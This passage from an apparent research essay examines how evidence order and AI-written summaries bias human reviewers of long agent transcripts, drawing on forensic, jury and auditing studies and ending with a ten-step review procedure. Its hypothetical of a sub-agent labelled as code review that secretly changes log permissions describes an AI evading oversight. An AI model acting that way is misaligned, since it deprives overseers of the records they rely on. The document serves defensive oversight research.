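| One at a time | 62% | 58% | 10 points | 4 points |
| All together | 72% | 64% | 18 points | 8 points |

Schreiner and colleagues did find an order effect. The more strongly people believed a hypothesis beforehand, the more they updated when confirming results came after disconfirming ones, compared with the reverse or an alternating order. The researchers think people remember individual results and combine them when they have to answer. If so, keeping the findings visible beside the rating box should help, because reviewers would rely less on memory.

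An earlier experiment suggests that the last item can still have extra influence even when the items appear on a single screen. Schreiner, Quevedo Pütter and Rebholz, in *Time for an Update*, gave 297 German speakers 20 hypotheses, each with 4 to 12 study results. Ticks and crosses along an arrow showed the results from oldest to newest. For the same proportion of ticks, people's final belief was 1.65 percentage points higher when the newest result was a tick (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 2.5).

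That is far smaller than the gaps of 15 points or more in some mock-jury experiments, but the display may not explain the difference, because no group saw the results one at a time. Participants also gave their rating on a separate page, so they could not look at the results while answering. Giving the newest study some extra weight may also be sensible, since later researchers can build on earlier work.

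### Recording a judgment before the summary appears

A fingerprint examiner who studies a suspect's print first may then "find" its features in a smudged print from the crime scene. To prevent this, Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, propose a forensic procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner analyses the crime-scene print, documents the analysis and records their confidence in it before seeing the suspect's print.

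An older version of the method let examiners change their first analysis freely as long as they documented the changes. Dror and colleagues object that documentation makes a biased change visible but does not prevent it. They suggest limiting the number of changes, or letting examiners add to the first analysis but not delete from it. Under another option, examiners could revise tentative judgments fairly easily, but changes to confident ones would either require a blind review by a second examiner or be forbidden.

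An expanded version of the method covers other kinds of evidence and starts with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. *Biased and Biasing* gives the example of a detective who should watch camera footage before reading eyewitness testimony. By the same reasoning, an overseer should see log entries before an AI summary, because the summary is one model's interpretation of them.

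Experts sometimes disagree on how to apply these criteria. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* asked 52 legal psychologists how they would review a child's police interview and a suspect's statement. Nineteen would read the interview transcript, then watch the recording, then read the suspect's statement. Sixteen would watch the recording before reading the transcript. Some valued the recording as the original evidence, while others feared that the child's visible emotions would sway them. *Decision-making at the crime scene* adds that it is unclear how investigators could apply the method at a scene. An organisation should therefore choose an order in advance rather than leave it to each reviewer.

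*Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) tested the central idea of withholding potentially biasing information until later. The study gave 308 people, most with no experience of risk assessment, the case of a fictional man in prison for rape. Participants applied a standard risk scale based on his age and criminal history, and the result was a below-average risk of reoffending. Two groups also read details that the scale does not use, such as the man's lack of empathy for his victim. All participants then said whether their own estimate of the risk was higher than, lower than or equal to the scale's.

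| When participants read the extra details | Share whose estimate differed from the scale's |
|---|---|
| Never | 48% |
| Before applying the scale | 76% |
| After applying the scale | 72% |

Nearly all of those who differed thought the risk was higher. Reading the details later made little difference, and 53 of the 103 people who did so cited them as a reason to raise the risk. In Oberlader and Verschuere's analysis, the data were about 7.5 times more likely if the later timing had no benefit than if it had one. The 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points, so a modest benefit remains possible.

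Kukucka and Quigley-McBride object that the forensic method would exclude irrelevant details altogether, not show them later. Oberlader and Verschuere reply, in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025), that psychologists who assess offenders get little guidance on which information to use, and so probably often use irrelevant details. The critics also point out that the experiment told participants the correct score on the scale, which experts would not learn in practice. Oberlader and Verschuere accept this limitation and agree that other parts of the method still need testing, including a record of how an assessment changes as new information arrives.

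Participants filled in the scale early, but they gave their own view of the risk only once, after any extra details. The experiment is evidence that showing information later is not enough by itself. It did not test the question that matters most for overseers, which is whether people would resist the information better if they had first written down their own judgment.

Other work does not fill this gap. *Context Effects in Forensic Entomology and Use of Sequential Unmasking in Casework* recommends the method to scientists who study insects on bodies, and illustrates it with a small casework trial in Australia. Stephens and Neal (2026), in *A Digital Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded Toolkit for Information Management In Forensic Psychology*, plan to test their software on mock cases with about 600 licensed evaluators. They will study how the evaluators prioritise information and how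 usable the software is, so the results will not establish whether the software reduces bias.

The equivalent for an overseer would be to read part of the record and enter a rating before seeing the summary. Two findings suggest this might not remove the summary's influence. White and colleagues found that rating one item can make a person respond more extremely to the next item if it contrasts with the first. In Wang and colleagues' shopping experiment, the summary seems to have influenced the final rating at least as much when it came after the reviews as when it came before them.

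Recording a first judgment is still useful because the organisation can compare it with the final one to see how much the reviewer's judgment changed. Reviewers cannot reliably report this themselves. If the summary turns out to be wrong, the first judgment also shows whether the reviewer had noticed the problem before reading the summary.

### Links from the summary to the record

If each sentence of a summary links to its source, a reviewer can check a finding without relying on the summary's wording or order. Pilditch and colleagues built such links into Transect, but they demonstrate the tool on one run and do not test whether it improves reviewers' decisions. Reviewers also may not use the links. The physicians in Verma and colleagues' study had references to the original notes but still answered most questions from the summary alone. A review form could require the reviewer to open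 the source of any finding that would change the decision.

A link can also make a misleading label look correct. Transect's built-in classifier labels sub-agents according to the instructions they received, which may differ from what they did. Suppose the main agent asks a sub-agent to review some code, and the sub-agent also changes who can see the logs. A reviewer who follows the label "code review" to the sub-agent's instructions will find that the two match. The link should also lead to the sub-agent's actions, with a few turns before and after for context.

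Links cannot lead to an event that the summary omits, but some of Transect's scanners could help because they extract recorded events, such as operator messages, without using a language model. Pilditch and colleagues also used custom scanners to trace which agents had opened shared files. A similar scanner could list every change to log permissions, whether it occurred at turn 3 or turn 290. Because no model decides which entries to keep, position bias cannot remove any. The scanner would still miss kinds of events that nobody had thought to search for.

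### Training, warnings and a second look

Teaching people to assess evidence better does not reliably prevent order effects. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, the 1993 study, trained participants to understand the task as fully as possible and to judge the pieces of evidence better. They still showed a significant recency effect, though training might have made it smaller.

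The same study found that recency depended mainly on how far apart two pieces of evidence were in value, even when both pointed the same way. This contradicts the belief-adjustment model, which predicts no order effect for evidence that points the same way when people judge whether a claim is true. Order may therefore affect a reviewer's judgment even when every finding in a summary is alarming.

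Warning reviewers about order effects is unlikely to work better. Oberlader and Verschuere cite a 2006 meta-analysis of 8,474 participants in which inadmissible evidence influenced jurors' verdicts even though they had been instructed to ignore it. Correcting for order is harder than ignoring evidence, because reviewers have to use every finding but adjust its weight, without knowing from the warning how much to adjust it or even in which direction.

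Changing what people do seems more promising, at least in auditing. *Eliminating recency with self‐review* (Ashton and Kennedy, 2002) found recency in staff auditors judging whether a company could stay in business, but a simple technique for reviewing their own judgment eliminated it. *An Analysis of Group Influences on Going Concern Auditor Judgments* (2003) found recency in experienced auditors who made the same kind of judgment alone, but it was not an important effect when groups made the judgment.

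Experience may also reduce order effects. *Recency effects in belief revision* (1994) found that it reduced recency in auditors, but in Pei and colleagues' study of tax professionals, order affected experienced professionals more than inexperienced ones. Experience takes years to gain, but an organisation can have its reviewers reconsider their judgment or discuss it with a colleague now.

### Giving different reviewers different orders

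Counterbalancing works with both human reviewers and model inputs. In the simplest version, two reviewers read the same findings in opposite orders and rate them separately. If one puts the likelihood of misuse at 70% and the other at 50%, order may be the reason, and the team knows to re-examine the findings.

A single disagreement between reviewers is weak evidence of an order effect, because reviewers also differ in how cautious they are. If ratings by reviewers who read the evidence in the same order have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two of those ratings has a standard deviation of about 21 points. A 20-point gap would therefore be common even without an order effect.

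Order effects are easier to detect across many records. In each pair of reviewers, one reads the alarming findings first and the other reads them last, and the team subtracts the first reviewer's rating from the second's. If the team assigns the orders at random, personal differences between reviewers tend to cancel out. In this example, about 18 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting an average order effect of 15 points.

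Two opposite orders have the same weakness for people as for models, because items in the middle stay in the middle. With four findings and four reviewers, a Williams design solves this. The first order is ABDC, and each later order replaces every letter with the next one, with D becoming A:

| Reviewer | Order | Weight this reviewer gives item A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, D, C | 0.8 |
| 2 | B, C, A, D | 1.1 |
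| 3 | C, D, B, A | 1.2 |
| 4 | D, A, C, B | 0.9 |

Across the four reviewers, each item appears once in each position and once directly after every other item. For example, B comes directly after A for reviewer 1, after D for reviewer 3 and after C for reviewer 4. If B looks worse directly after A, perhaps because A is reassuring, this affects only one reviewer in four.

The weights in the table are invented. They assume that every reviewer has the same recency effect, giving the first item a weight of 0.8, the second 0.9, the third 1.1 and the last 1.2. Item A's average weight is 1.0, as is every other item's, so averaging the four ratings removes the advantage of any position from the team's overall rating.

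Counterbalancing does not change any individual reviewer's judgment. Reviewer 3 still gives item A one and a half times as much weight as reviewer 1 does. If whoever is on duty decides alone whether to stop an agent, counterbalancing only prevents the errors from all being in the same direction. Averaging also does not remove errors that all four reviewers share, such as failing to consider an event that the summary omitted.

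### What these methods cost

The main drawback is the extra time reviewers need. Having four people read every summary would take four times as long as having one. Giving every tenth record to a second reviewer would add only about 10%, and would still show over time whether order affects the organisation's decisions. Asking reviewers to look at the record before the summary also takes back some of the time the summary was meant to save, so it makes most sense for serious cases and a random sample of routine ones.

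A full Williams design quickly becomes impractical as the number of findings grows. Six findings require six orders, and an odd number generally requires twice as many orders as findings, so five findings require ten.

Reordering evidence for reviewers can destroy information, just as it can in a model's input. The team should therefore keep dependent findings, such as an approval and its later withdrawal, together and in sequence, and vary only the order of independent ones.

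Varying the order also complicates the audit trail. An investigator may later need to know exactly what a reviewer saw before making a decision, so the software has to store each reviewer's version instead of one shared copy. A note about "the third finding" can also refer to different findings for different reviewers. Permanent labels and turn numbers avoid this confusion.

A team can use both linear sequential unmasking, which needs a fixed order, and counterbalancing, which varies the order. It can fix the order of the stages, with the record before the summary and the decision last, and vary only the order of independent findings within the summary.

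### A procedure for one long transcript

The following procedure is for two reviewers of a 580-turn agent run. "Tested" means researchers have tried a step's main idea on people in another setting, such as a mock trial or an audit. Researchers don't seem to have tested any of the steps with reviewers of agent transcripts.

1. Before anyone reads the run, the team writes down the question and what would justify action. For example, reviewers should escalate the case if the agent probably changed who could see its logs without permission. *Inferred.*

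2. Software lists recorded events, such as operator messages and permission changes, without using a language model. Each reviewer reads this list in chronological order and opens the turns around anything relevant. They also open a few turns from every fifth of the run, so that they see some of the middle. *Inferred from the forensic principle of starting with the most objective evidence.*

3. Each reviewer records a provisional rating, their confidence in it and their reasons. The software then locks this entry and opens the AI summary. *Inferred. Forensic scientists recommend recording a judgment first, but Oberlader and Verschuere tested only the later arrival of information.*

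4. The reviewers read the whole summary on one screen, with no score boxes between findings. *Partly tested. Qiao and Lagnado found no reliable order effect when people judged the latest evidence as a set, but a single screen did not remove the small recency effect in Schreiner and colleagues' study with the arrow.*

5. One reviewer sees the independent findings in one order and the other sees them in reverse. Findings that depend on each other stay together in chronological order. *Inferred. The averaging follows from arithmetic, but whether it improves decisions about agent runs is unknown.*

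6. Each reviewer opens the source of every finding that could change the decision, including the sub-agent's actions and the neighbouring turns. They compare the summary with the event list from step 2 and note anything missing. *Inferred.*

7. Each reviewer goes back over the evidence for and against misuse and then gives one final rating. *Partly tested. Self-review eliminated recency in Ashton and Kennedy's auditors, but their technique may not work in the same way here.*

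8. Reviewers may add to their notes from step 3 but not delete them. If someone reverses a judgment they were confident about, a third person who has not seen the summary checks the relevant turns. *Inferred from Dror and colleagues' proposals.*

9. The two reviewers compare their ratings and discuss any large difference before the team decides. *Partly tested. Recency stopped being important when groups of auditors made the judgment, but a pair of reviewers may behave differently.*

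10. The team saves both orders and all the ratings. After about 20 such reviews, it checks whether the reviewers who read the alarming findings last gave consistently higher or lower ratings. *Inferred from standard statistical methods.*

Steps 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 work for a routine run with only one reviewer. When time is very short, the event list in step 2 is probably the most useful of these, because it can reveal an event the summary left out.
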